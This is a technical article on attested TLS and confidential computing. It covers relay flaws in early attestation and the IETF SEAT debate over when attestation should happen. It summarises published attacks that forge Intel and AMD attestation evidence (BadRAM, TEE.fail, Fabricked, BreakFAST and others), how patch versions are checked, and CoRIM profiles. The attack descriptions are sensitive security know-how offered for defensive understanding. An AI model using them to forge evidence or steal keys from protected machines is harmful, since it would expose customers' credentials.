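Sardar and several of the draft's other authors found the flaws and are campaigning against early attestation, so their summary should be read with some care. The published advisories they count include one from Edgeless Systems, rated 9.0 to 10.0, whose title concerns policies that fail to detect substituted software images. The fault is serious, but the advisory's title does not indicate that the timing of attestation caused it. They also write that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has "attested to" the problem, but the statement they quote is about digital sovereignty and does not mention relay attacks.

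The main result has better support. The ESORICS 2026 security conference accepted the paper after peer review, and the team published its ProVerif models and reports that several IETF participants reproduced the findings. Anjuna, a confidential-computing vendor with a commercial interest in the technology's reputation, also accepts that the flaw is real. Its article *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines suggesting that confidential computing's core trust mechanism is broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, while the hardware and remote attestation itself still work. That seems a fair reading of the relay results, though the distinction doesn't help a customer who has already sent credentials over such a connection.

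### Why changing the TEE does not cure it

According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects Cocos AI on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Neither chip interprets the report data it signs, so either will produce a valid signature even if the software supplies a value that does not identify the connection. Moving the bookkeeping agent from Intel servers to AMD ones would therefore not reduce the customer's exposure.

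For the same reason, a profile that defined every field of an Intel quote could still permit relays if it did not specify how to tie the quote to the connection. A general profile could set that rule once for all TEEs. But each vendor's evidence would still need its own checking code, which can fail in different ways. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two further advisories, each with a score of 9.1. One concerned evidence tied to the wrong session during Intel TDX verification. In the other, the verifier could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data.

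### The dispute over timing

At a 2024 conference, Sardar argued for attesting during the handshake, saying that it combined high security with low latency, while post-handshake attestation was slow. Sardar now opposes the approach because of the later formal analysis.

Sardar and colleagues now argue that early attestation adds complexity without improving security. Repeated checks on a long connection require a post-handshake mechanism anyway, and the same mechanism can run right after the handshake for customers who need only one check. They also object that producing and verifying quotes inside the handshake causes a delay that an attacker could exploit.

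The main post-handshake proposal is *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. It uses a TLS exporter, which derives a new value from a completed connection's secrets. In slides from March 2026, Usama and Tiru (2026), who are Sardar and the co-author Tirumaleswar Reddy, give the main calculation:

report data = H(public TLS key ‖ exporter value)

The agent signs this with the platform's evidence. Further exporter values tie the certificate, signature and Finished messages of the attestation exchange to the same connection. In the three-machine case, the genuine machine would use the exporter value from its connection to the attacker. The customer would compute a different value and reject the quote, even if the attacker had stolen the TLS key.

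The evidence for this design is less complete than the evidence against the seven early ones. In the September draft, Sardar and colleagues write only that they "believe" post-handshake attestation can meet the application-key goal. Sardar also helped write the proposal.

Supporters of early attestation worry about the time between the end of the handshake and the end of the attestation check. According to IETF minutes from November 2025, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before the check has succeeded. With early attestation, a failed check ends the handshake before any application data can flow. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed post-handshake check cannot protect data already sent.

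Their document is an individual Internet-Draft, version 00 of July 2026, which expires on 5 January 2027. It recommends combining both kinds for long connections that need trust from the start. For small devices, according to the draft, using a single protocol for the first check and later ones would avoid two separate code paths. The draft also describes how to make post-handshake attestation safer by running a separate program beside the application that holds back all data until the check succeeds. The bookkeeping customer's credential store could easily do this, since it already waits for a verdict before releasing anything. Existing software that sends data as soon as it connects would be harder to adapt.

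A more technical disagreement is whether evidence must contain a value derived from a shared secret. Sardar and colleagues say it must, and criticize the current early proposal for lacking one. Ritz and colleagues allow a public value, such as a hash of the handshake messages, because every connection uses new keys and so produces a different hash. The Finished message later confirms that nobody altered the handshake.

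Independent work gives the public-value approach some support. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a prototype called TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's public value gʸ in the evidence. An attacker who substituted a different public value would cause a mismatch, and one who forwarded the original could not compute the shared secret without knowing y. This works only if y stays inside the TEE, so TLSLatch relies on the measured kernel and TLS software to generate and use y properly, and on an observer to confirm which connection it came from.

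The two sides also make different assumptions about a leaked TLS key. Sardar's team assumes the attacker has the key and asks whether the connection is still safe. Ritz and colleagues defer proof that the key cannot leave the TEE to another specification. A customer who adopted their architecture without that specification would lack the protection the architecture assumes.

### Where the IETF's SEAT group stands

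The IETF formed the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) group to extend TLS 1.3 for attestation in a way that is meant to work with any TEE. According to Sardar, SEAT is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. The group's two camps overlap. An IETF notice from October 2025 lists Sheffer, Fossati, Mihalcea and Reddy as Sardar's co-authors on the post-handshake proposal, and those four also wrote the main early proposal.

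That early proposal, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), is meant to let both sides use any attestation technology. Version 06, dated 5 August 2026, adds a post-handshake part for later checks. Sardar and colleagues maintain that its early part is still vulnerable to relay attacks, and they make the same criticism of another hybrid proposal, which Ritz published in March 2026.

Both sides agree that evidence must be tied to the connection. People from both groups wrote the use-case draft that IETF participants discussed in June 2026. It calls this binding "paramount for all use cases" and cites CVE-2026-33697 as the reason. Under the draft, attestation should also complement ordinary server authentication, not replace it, and evidence should be tied to a machine identifier to prevent diversion.

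The group was asked in March 2026 to consider adopting the post-handshake proposal, and it discussed the proposal's binding properties again in July. As of mid-September, it had not adopted a protocol for attested TLS with either timing.

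## How the hardware's own evidence has been forged

A relay attack passes on genuine evidence from the wrong machine, but researchers have also falsified the chip's own evidence. In some attacks they stole a signing key and could then sign any statement. In others they altered the memory that holds the measurement, so the chip signed a false value even though the key stayed secret. The newest attacks on AMD processors misconfigure the chip so that its protections fail while its evidence still looks correct.

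The table lists the main results since late 2024. DDR4 and DDR5 are the two generations of memory in current servers.

| Attack | Made public | What fails | Platform | Access the attacker needs | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | Measured memory | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software, and usually a memory module | About $10 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Measured memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Host software and the motherboard | About $50 |
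| WireTap | October 2025 | Signing key | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Host software and the motherboard | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Signing keys | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Host software and the motherboard | Under $1,000 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Chip configuration | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | None |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Chip configuration | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None |
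| Staleus | June 2026 | Chip configuration | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None |

### Stolen signing keys

The first thefts of Intel's attestation keys required only software. In 2018 Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack that exploited the way Intel processors run some instructions ahead of time. It could read an enclave's memory, including the attestation key in Intel's Quoting Enclave. Intel was still using EPID, an anonymous signature scheme, so anyone who forged an attestation with a stolen key was anonymous too. Intel responded with microcode updates and new keys.

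*SGX.Fail* (2022), by van Schaik and colleagues, showed how slowly such repairs reached real services. The team obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private transactions in SGX enclaves. The network still accepted machines that lacked the fix for a publicly known flaw.

The recent hardware attacks exploit a change that Intel made when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers. The original memory encryption produced a different ciphertext every time the processor wrote the same value. Server chips use deterministic encryption, so writing the same value to the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel made the change so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

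The drawback is that someone who can watch the wires between processor and memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. If one memory location held only "approve" or "reject", an observer would see just two ciphertexts there. Once they learned what one of them meant, they could read every later decision.

WireTap used this weakness to steal an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap applies only to third-generation Xeon processors, and the same researchers then extended the method to DDR5. The extended attack, also called TEE.fail, applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

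TEE.fail also lowered the estimated equipment cost of such an attack, from about $170,000 in earlier work to under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system kernel. An operator who owns the server already has that control, as well as physical access to the hardware.

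On Intel servers, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which is used to authenticate the Quoting Enclave and, through it, every SGX and TDX quote from that machine. With this key, the team could certify its own attestation key and sign any SGX or TDX report without running a TEE. A forger could do the same and fill in the fields that the bookkeeping customer's verifier checks, so that the quote showed the measurement of the approved $500 payment program, debugging off, and a hash of whatever public key the forger chose.

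The forged processor evidence also undermined the GPU's evidence. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers under TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer while an LLM interface and a notebook server ran without any TEE protection. They did not need to steal a key from NVIDIA. Designs such as Omega rely on measured software in the processor's TEE to check that the GPU is attached to the same machine, but an attacker can use a forged processor quote to make it appear that this software is running when it isn't.

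The AMD result is narrower. Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory wiring. The team used such a device to extract a signing key from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The key belonged to the software in the virtual machine, not to AMD. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk goes further than the team's own summary, listing AMD SEV-SNP among the platforms from which TEE.fail extracted attestation keys.

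The distinction may matter little to an agent's customer, since a thief with the agent's own signing key can sign as the agent while AMD's evidence stays genuine. The team did something similar to Secret Network on Intel hardware. Without taking the attestation keys, it extracted one node's private key directly from its enclave and used that key to get the master key that all the network's validators share.

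*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the third generation of AMD's server processors. The attackers ran their own code on AMD's security processor, the small separate processor that measures virtual machines and signs their evidence. They then read AMD's own root secret, the seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. This is worse than stealing a single key, because AMD recovers from other flaws by deriving new keys from that seed.

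### False measurements under a genuine signature

An attacker who can't get the signing key may still be able to change what the processor signs. Each memory module has a small chip that describes the module to the server. According to a notice by the server maker MiTAC Computing, the BadRAM attack alters this description to make the module appear larger than it is. Two addresses can then lead to the same memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't protect.

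Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes how an attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaces its measurement with the one from the genuine version. In the bookkeeping case, the firm could run a payment program with a $900 limit and show the customer AMD's signature on the measurement of the $500 version, with a correct nonce and certificate chain.

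AMD released firmware that checks for such double addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM gets past this check because its device behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting addresses only later. The device costs $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). Keysight (2025) reports that the researchers used it to make AMD's security processor again issue a valid attestation for a virtual machine with a backdoor. On Intel's SGX, they recovered data from a victim's enclave.

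KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers took part, notes that the attack leaves no trace and that data-centre maintenance staff or a government agency could get the access it needs. Intel and AMD declined to fix it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the attack is outside the published threat model.

Battering RAM does not directly apply to DDR5 servers or to TDX, but TEE.fail affects both by a different method. On 14 September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported DDRop, a further attack on TDX and SEV-SNP.

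### Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus

Three attacks from ETH Zurich exploit the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. None of them requires equipment or physical access to the server.

AMD's security processor keeps a table in ordinary memory that records who owns each page, and the hardware checks the table before it allows an access. To set up the table, the security processor sends data across the internal network. But the cloud provider controls the server's start-up firmware and hypervisor, which configure parts of that network. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the underlying problem is that the security processor relies on its data arriving where it sent them, although software that AMD does not trust can divert them.

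AMD had already disclosed in October 2025 that an administrator could write to the ownership table while the security processor was setting it up. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists affected processors from three generations, Zen 3 to Zen 5.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that malicious start-up firmware could make the security processor's writes disappear. This leaves blank the table that should stop the hypervisor from reading or changing a protected virtual machine. The team forged attestation reports and switched on debugging in a victim's virtual machine, and none of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detected either action.

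*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs only an ordinary hypervisor's privileges, not control of the start-up firmware. It uses the security processor to change settings that the hypervisor is not allowed to change itself. This switches off the protection that stops attached devices from reading a virtual machine's memory. The attack worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors the researchers tested, took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, and required no knowledge of the victim's software. Like Fabricked, it allows forged attestation and debug access.

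In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used the hypervisor to make the security processor work from outdated copies of data, which let them forge the page where the processor keeps a virtual machine's measurement and debug setting. They then injected code into a fully attested virtual machine and biased the Linux kernel's random number generator. An attested agent usually uses that generator to create its signing key, so an attacker who could predict the output might work out the key and use it long after the attack.

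AMD accepted that the flaws were real and released fixes for its main server processors between November and December 2025. It gave most of them fairly low severity scores: 5.9 out of 10 for Fabricked, 5.9 and 8.5 for the two flaws behind BreakFAST, and 4.0 for Staleus. One reason is that the scoring system lowers the score when an attack requires high privileges. That makes sense for most software, but in confidential computing the highly privileged host is the attacker the technology is supposed to stop.

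AMD and the researchers also describe Staleus differently. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says a practical attack depends on precise timing, and rates the flaw only for loss of integrity. Schlüter and Shinde report a 100% success rate without controlling the victim's execution step by step, and say they could read memory as well as change it. Their account should carry more weight because they built and tested the attack, while AMD's notice does not report a failed attempt to reproduce it.

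Nobody has published the equivalent for Intel, but this is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first and gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has released much of the relevant source code. *BreakFAST* (2026), the team's summary page, leaves open whether Intel's and Arm's platforms have similar weaknesses, but *Staleus* (2026) rules out that particular attack on TDX and Arm CCA because neither bases its trust on a separate security processor of this kind.

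The ETH Zurich team has since found more AMD flaws, Mior and Skyfall, according to The Hacker News. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor to exploit either one, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS. AMD listed a first set of fixes for 12 August 2026 and planned the complete platform firmware for November (Skyfall) and December (Mior).

### The disagreement over physical access

Intel and AMD each treat the two groups of attacks very differently. AMD assigned public vulnerability numbers to the ETH Zurich findings and fixed them, because its threat model assumes a hostile hypervisor. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In its notice, Intel also maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

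Vendors have reasonable grounds for the exclusion. They design server TEEs for data centres, which have locks, guards and staff records. Protecting against someone with access to the memory wiring would probably reduce speed or capacity, as it did in the original SGX. Most customers of a large cloud provider also worry more about intruders and rogue software than about a technician tampering with the hardware.

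Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Some networks let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as its attestation is valid. A hobbyist can now carry out a physical attack for under $1,000, so the operators of such services can no longer easily claim, as they often have, that these attacks require a laboratory and expensive equipment.

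Forough and colleagues include malicious infrastructure operators among the adversaries that confidential computing should protect an agent against. Whether the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters to the bookkeeping customer depends on who has the server. If the firm rents it from a large cloud provider, the firm's employees cannot open the case, and the vendors' threat model fits the customer's main worry about the firm. If the firm keeps the server in its office, the people the customer distrusts have all the time they need to tamper with it. The quote would look the same in both cases, because it doesn't show where the machine is or who can touch it.

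The boundary is more flexible than the notices suggest. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released firmware against it as an extra layer of defence. AMD also added a bit to the platform information in the evidence so that a verifier can see whether the fix is present. The different response to TEE.fail may be partly practical, since Intel has indicated, according to Chuang and colleagues, that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in existing processors.

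Vendors also treat most side channels as out of scope. These reveal information through timing or patterns of memory access without breaking the encryption. *TDXRay* (2026) examines what the host can still observe about a TDX virtual machine, and notes that most deployments leave this problem to application developers, who lack practical tools for it. In its response to the paper, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD calls the techniques known and out of scope, and recommends existing good practices such as constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data. This advice is sound against an observer in software, but it does not protect against a device on the memory wiring. TEE.fail used such a device to extract a key from OpenSSL code that was already constant-time.

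### Patches, version numbers and revoked keys

To recover from an ordinary firmware flaw, the vendor releases a fix with a higher version number, the operator installs it, and the verifier starts to reject evidence with a lower number. The last step matters most to a remote customer, because a hostile operator will install the fix only if the verifier rejects evidence from the old version.

For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) publishes the numbers that a verifier needs:

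| Processor family | Fix released | Minimum SNP firmware version in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D (29), and mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C (28) |
| EPYC 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 (5) |

An EPYC 9004 server that reports version 27 therefore lacks the fix, while an EPYC 9005 server that reports version 5 has it. A verifier that applied one minimum version to all AMD processors would misjudge one of these servers. A hurried reader could also misunderstand the notice, because its summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products" while its table includes the older families.

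AMD published this notice on 14 April 2026, about four months after the fixes. The delay gave operators time to install the fixes, but until AMD published the notice, customers had no public reason to require a higher version, and an unpatched server would have passed their checks.

Customers have less information for checking the fixes for the other two attacks, BreakFAST and Staleus. AMD (2026) published its BreakFAST notice on 12 May and removed the version values and mitigation bits from it on 24 September. The Staleus notice does not list any. The fixes appear to be in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fix, with the same version names and release dates, so a customer could require the Fabricked minimums for all three. This probably helps, but AMD does not say that meeting those minimums means the other fixes are present. The packages also include start-up firmware, which SEV-SNP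 does not measure, so the evidence cannot show that the operator installed the whole package.

A stolen key is harder to recover from. TEE.fail took its key from a machine whose status was UpToDate, Intel's best rating, and forged quotes had that status too. Intel renews certification keys with each security update, so a stolen key should eventually go out of date when Intel raises the requirement for UpToDate status. But an attacker who still has the machine can install the update and steal the new key in the same way, because the weakness is in the hardware.

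Intel can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Customers can't detect it by checking a quote, because the forger can produce a valid signature over any nonce they send. The thief may also own the machine and have good reason to hide the theft. Since certificates are now specific to a machine, revoking one does not disturb other customers.

Even a version check can fail on the EPYC Milan processors with the exposed seed. AMD's chips derive each signing key from the secret seed and the firmware version numbers, so someone with the seed should be able to compute the key for a version that the machine is not running, including one that contains the fix. The customer would then see false evidence that the machine had been updated. Raising the minimum version again would not help, so the customer would have to reject that particular chip or, if nobody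 knows which chips are affected, the whole generation.

None of these measures recovers secrets that have already leaked. The bookkeeping customer would need to change the bank credentials, and should do so whenever the vendor discloses a flaw that the server had at the time. The damage is smaller if each machine has its own short-lived credentials instead of a shared master key like Secret Network's.

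### Controlling where the machine is

Better memory encryption would address the cause of WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, but it requires new processors. *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for them unrealistic as of 2026. It notes that the consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The available remedies are instead meant to keep attackers away from the machine.

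The simplest defence is to accept only servers in a data centre that the customer trusts. A bus attack requires installing a device on the motherboard, which is difficult in a well-run data centre. But the customer then has to trust the data centre's operator, and often the TEE was meant to remove that need. Guards and cameras also don't stop BreakFAST or Staleus, which the operator can run from a keyboard.

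A customer who trusts a data centre still needs to know that the agent is running there. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to link a confidential virtual machine's evidence to a TPM that identifies the provider's machine. Chuang and colleagues, who disclosed TEE.fail, report that several deployments then moved to checks of this kind. The scheme works only if the TPM's evidence identifies the same processor that signed the quote. Otherwise, a forger with a stolen Intel key could rent a genuine server in the approved data centre, collect its TPM evidence, and present it with a forged quote for software running at home. The provider must also be honest about which TPMs it owns.

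An allowlist of individual processors is stricter. The customer, or an organisation it trusts, records the identity of each machine in a secure location, and the credential store refuses all others. This would have stopped the basic TEE.fail forgery, because the stolen key came from a machine the attacker controlled and its certificate would not be on the list. TEE Anchor takes this approach for several kinds of TEE.

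The list is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Someone may have stolen a server's key before the data centre bought the server, for example if it was second-hand, and a technician could tamper with the server during a repair. Somebody also has to update the list whenever a server or processor is replaced. This is easy for the bookkeeping firm with one rented server, but a cloud provider that moves virtual machines among thousands of servers would need to automate it. Networks that let anyone contribute a machine would lose the openness that attracted their users if they relied on such a list.

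A verifier could also require evidence from two vendors, so that a flaw in one maker's chips isn't enough to forge it. But the borrowed NVIDIA report shows that two valid signatures may add little unless something reliable links the devices.

A stronger version would split the bank credentials between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that neither could use them alone. An attacker with a BreakFAST exploit would get only the AMD half. The protection would be weaker against TEE.fail or DDRop, which affect both makers, particularly if the same operator had both servers in the same room. The two machines would also have to process every payment jointly without either one assembling the complete credentials, which ordinary banking software does not support. Accepting evidence from either vendor, by contrast, lets an attacker choose which chip to break.

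## Attestation profiles written for one vendor's hardware

AMD published the firmware versions that fix Fabricked as a table in a security notice, so someone has to copy the numbers into each verifier by hand. A signed, machine-readable file would save this work and make it harder to apply one processor family's minimum version to another by mistake. The IETF is developing a general format for such files, and several authors have written profiles that adapt it to Intel, AMD or Arm hardware.

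### CoRIM, a format for reference values and endorsements

A Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a file in which a chip maker, software developer or other supplier gives verifiers its reference values and endorsements. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines the format. The draft is not yet a standard. Version 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in last call, when the working group gathers final comments, and expires on 5 May 2027.

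A manifest uses the compact CBOR encoding, and the supplier normally signs it. It may name a profile and a validity period. Most of its content consists of statements about particular hardware or software components:

- A reference value describes an acceptable state, such as the hash of an approved firmware image.
- An endorsed value adds a fact that the evidence does not contain, such as a certification result.
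- A conditional endorsement adds a fact only if the evidence meets a condition. If version 1.0 of a component has a known vulnerability, for example, the verifier can attach the vulnerability's name to every machine that reports version 1.0.

The verifier records each claim and who made it, starting with the machine's evidence once it has checked the signature. If a claim matches a supplier's reference value, the verifier records it again under the supplier's authority. It then adds any endorsements whose conditions the record meets and passes the record to the software that applies the customer's policy. That software can therefore distinguish a version number that only the machine has reported from one that the supplier has also approved.

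### What Intel's profile adds

*Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoRIM to SGX, TDX and some other Intel components. Three of the five authors work at Intel and one works at Arm. The profile is an individual Internet-Draft intended as an informational document. Version 07, dated 28 May 2026, expired on 29 November 2026, and no version 08 had appeared by early December. According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the working group's adopted drafts in April 2026 included CoRIM but no profile for Intel, AMD or Arm processors.

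The profile defines sixteen fields. These matter most for the bookkeeping customer:

| Field | Contents | How the verifier compares it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | MRENCLAVE, or its TDX counterpart MRTD | Equal to a reference value, on an approved list, or not on a blocked list |
| Signer | MRSIGNER | The same |
| Attributes | Flags, including debug | Equal in the bits that a mask selects |
| Security version | The number the enclave's developer chose | At least the minimum |
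| Component versions | Sixteen numbers for the platform | Each at least its own minimum |
| TCB evaluation number | The number of an Intel TCB data set | At least the minimum |
| TCB status | For example, OutOfDate | Against a list of statuses |
| Vendor | The TEE maker's name | Exactly equal |

The verifier compares the sixteen component versions by position, as in Intel's rule for TCB levels. That rule also uses PCESVN, the security version of the certification enclave. The profile has no separate field for PCESVN, so a manifest would presumably describe the enclave as a component with its own security version.

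A customer can require a minimum TCB evaluation number to rule out verdicts based on old Intel data, which might mark an unpatched server UpToDate.

Under the profile, the attested machine may report its own TCB status and evaluation number. An SGX quote contains neither, because the verifier works them out from Intel's tables. A hostile host that could set its own status would report UpToDate. CoRIM records who made each claim, so a careful customer would accept a status only from Intel or from a verifier that had looked it up.

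Any software can write "Intel" in the vendor field, so a verifier has to confirm the hardware's maker through the certificate chain.

Lists of measurements are useful when several builds are in service. The customer can approve three releases of the payment program at once, or block one release with a known flaw. A blocklist alone is unsafe because an intruder's program would not be on it, so the customer would also have to check the program's signer.

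### Version 7 against a minimum of 8

Suppose version 7 of the payment program has a bug that allows some payments above the $500 limit. The firm fixes the bug in version 8 and publishes a manifest with a minimum version of 8. A server then sends a quote that reports version 7.

1. The verifier checks the quote's signatures and records version 7 as the machine's claim.
2. It checks the manifest's signature and profile, and finds the reference value 60010([2, 8]). The number 60010 marks a numeric comparison, 2 is the code for "greater than or equal to", and 8 is the minimum.
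3. It puts the evidence on the left and evaluates 7 ≥ 8. This is false, so it does not enter the version under the firm's authority.
4. The manifest also contains a conditional endorsement for every version up to 7. The condition is true, so the verifier adds the status OutOfDate.
5. The customer's policy requires a version that the firm has approved, so the credential store withholds the bank credentials.

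Beaney and colleagues suggest the fourth step as a use for conditional endorsements. The customer sets the policy in the fifth step, and the IETF working group's charter leaves the format of such policies out of scope. Another customer might accept version 7 for a week with a lower spending limit.

A rule requiring exactly version 8 would also reject this quote, but it would reject version 9 too until the firm published another manifest, whereas a minimum-version rule accepts version 9 immediately.

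One sentence in the draft mistakenly describes the reference value as greater than or equal to the version in the evidence. A programmer who followed it would evaluate 8 ≥ 7 and approve the faulty program. The same passage then gives the correct rule, that the version in the evidence must be greater than or equal to the reference value.

Base CoRIM can express the same minimum as 553(8) without a vendor's profile, and Intel's profile accepts that form too. An earlier version of *Intel Profile for CoRIM* (Beaney, Draper and colleagues, 2023) described the base format as expecting identical values. Base CoRIM now also supports ranges of numbers and sets of permitted numbers or strings, which covers some of what Intel needed. The sixteen component versions and the TCB status remain specific to Intel.

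### What "genuine TEE: yes" would hide

A much simpler profile could have a single claim, "genuine TEE: yes". All four servers below would qualify for it, assuming each runs on a real Intel processor with an intact signing key.

| What the server runs | Decision with the detailed fields | Simple claim |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's payment program, version 8 | Release the credentials | Yes |
| The firm's payment program, version 7 | Withhold them, because the limit check is faulty | Yes |
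| Version 8 with debugging on | Withhold them, because the host can read the enclave's memory | Yes |
| An intruder's program, labelled version 8 | Withhold them, because the measurement and signer are wrong | Yes |

The simple claim would also be less useful after the decision. If the firm later finds a flaw in version 8, a customer who kept the detailed claims can find every server that reported that version and change the credentials those servers received. If the customer had kept only "yes", they would have to treat every server as suspect.

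A verifier could apply all the detailed checks itself and report only the final result. That would be safer, but the customer could not apply a stricter minimum version than the one the verifier chose. Intel's profile leaves this decision open because it does not define a format for attestation results. Beaney and colleagues point to other drafts for that format, including one for TDX from December 2024.

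### How a parser recognises the profile

Intel's profile has the identifier 2.16.840.1.113741.1.16.1, in which 113741 is Intel's registered number. A manifest contains the identifier in its profile field. Software can also attach it to the media type, the label that identifies the kind of file being sent. For example, an evidence token would arrive as "application/eat+cwt" with the identifier in the eat_profile parameter, so the receiving program can choose the right parser before it opens the token.

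A verifier that does not recognise the profile in a manifest must reject the whole manifest, even if it can read parts of it. This is stricter than the default for an EAT, where a receiver ignores claims it does not know. The stricter rule makes sense for reference values because a verifier that skipped an unfamiliar condition, such as "at least 8", and processed the rest could approve a machine that the supplier meant to exclude. Even when the verifier knows the profile, Birkholz and colleagues require it to treat any field it does not know how to compare as not matching.

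Rejecting a manifest can still lead to a bad decision if the customer's policy only checks for warnings. In the example above, the verifier would lose both the minimum version and the rule that adds OutOfDate, so a policy that refused only machines marked OutOfDate would release the credentials to version 7. A policy that required the firm's approval would be safer because it would withhold the credentials.

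Recognising the identifier may not be enough to parse the data either. CoRIM requires a new identifier for any change to a profile, but Intel's 2023 and 2026 drafts use the same one. A list comparison begins with 60010 in the 2023 draft and with 60020 or 60021 in the 2026 draft. A parser written for the older draft would accept the identifier and then fail to parse the newer lists. This is understandable in an unfinished draft, but anyone implementing it now should record which version they used.

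The profile covers evidence in certificates, CBOR tokens and SPDM messages, so the verifier also needs software to convert the binary fields of an ordinary SGX quote into the profile's terms. CoRIM leaves such conversions to other specifications. A mistake in the conversion, such as reading the product ID as the security version, would produce a wrong answer even if the quote were correctly signed and the manifest were correct.

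### The AMD and Arm counterparts

The AMD profile comes from Dionna Glaze of Google, not from AMD. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) covers the reference values and keys that a verifier needs to check SEV-SNP evidence. Version 02 dates from December 2024 and expired on 13 June 2025. An editor's copy, *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), is dated 16 July 2025 and has an expiry date of 17 January 2026.

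*A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) also covers reference values and keys. Version 04 dates from June 2026 and expires on 28 December 2026. Like the Intel and AMD profiles, it is an individual draft.

Some differences between the three platforms are only in name. Intel calls a protected virtual machine a trust domain, and Arm calls it a realm. Each platform records a hash of what the host loaded at launch, and on each platform a customer can check whether that hash matches an approved image. The hash values are not interchangeable, because each maker's hardware or firmware computes them differently. If the bookkeeping firm moves an identical disk image from Intel to AMD, it still has to publish a new reference value.

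Intel and AMD define patch levels differently. Intel's profile compares sixteen numbers and may add a status from Intel's tables. AMD sets a minimum firmware version for each processor family, sometimes with a mitigation bit. No formula converts one set of numbers into the other, so someone who understands both products would have to decide which AMD versions deserve the same confidence as Intel's UpToDate status.

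The platforms also record different things after launch. SEV-SNP has no equivalent of TDX's runtime registers, so a rule based on them could not be applied there unless the firm added a virtual TPM.

Verifiers may also find the signing key differently, even among one company's products. An SGX quote usually comes with its certificate chain. For Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), a separate attestation scheme, Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that looks up the device's public key by its identifier, so somebody has to supply that key in advance. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Endorsements* (Fossati, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2026) is PSA's own profile. Version 10, dated 29 June 2026, also covers certification status and expires on 31 December 2026.

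### The case for a specific profile

The main advantage of a vendor-specific profile is exactness. People who know a chip can specify which bit shows that debugging is on, which of sixteen numbers a microcode update changes, and which components must be present. The list of required components matters because a compromised machine might leave one out of its evidence, and a verifier that checked only what it received would not detect the omission. Beaney and colleagues therefore want manifests to describe the machine's full set of components, so that the verifier can check that none is missing.

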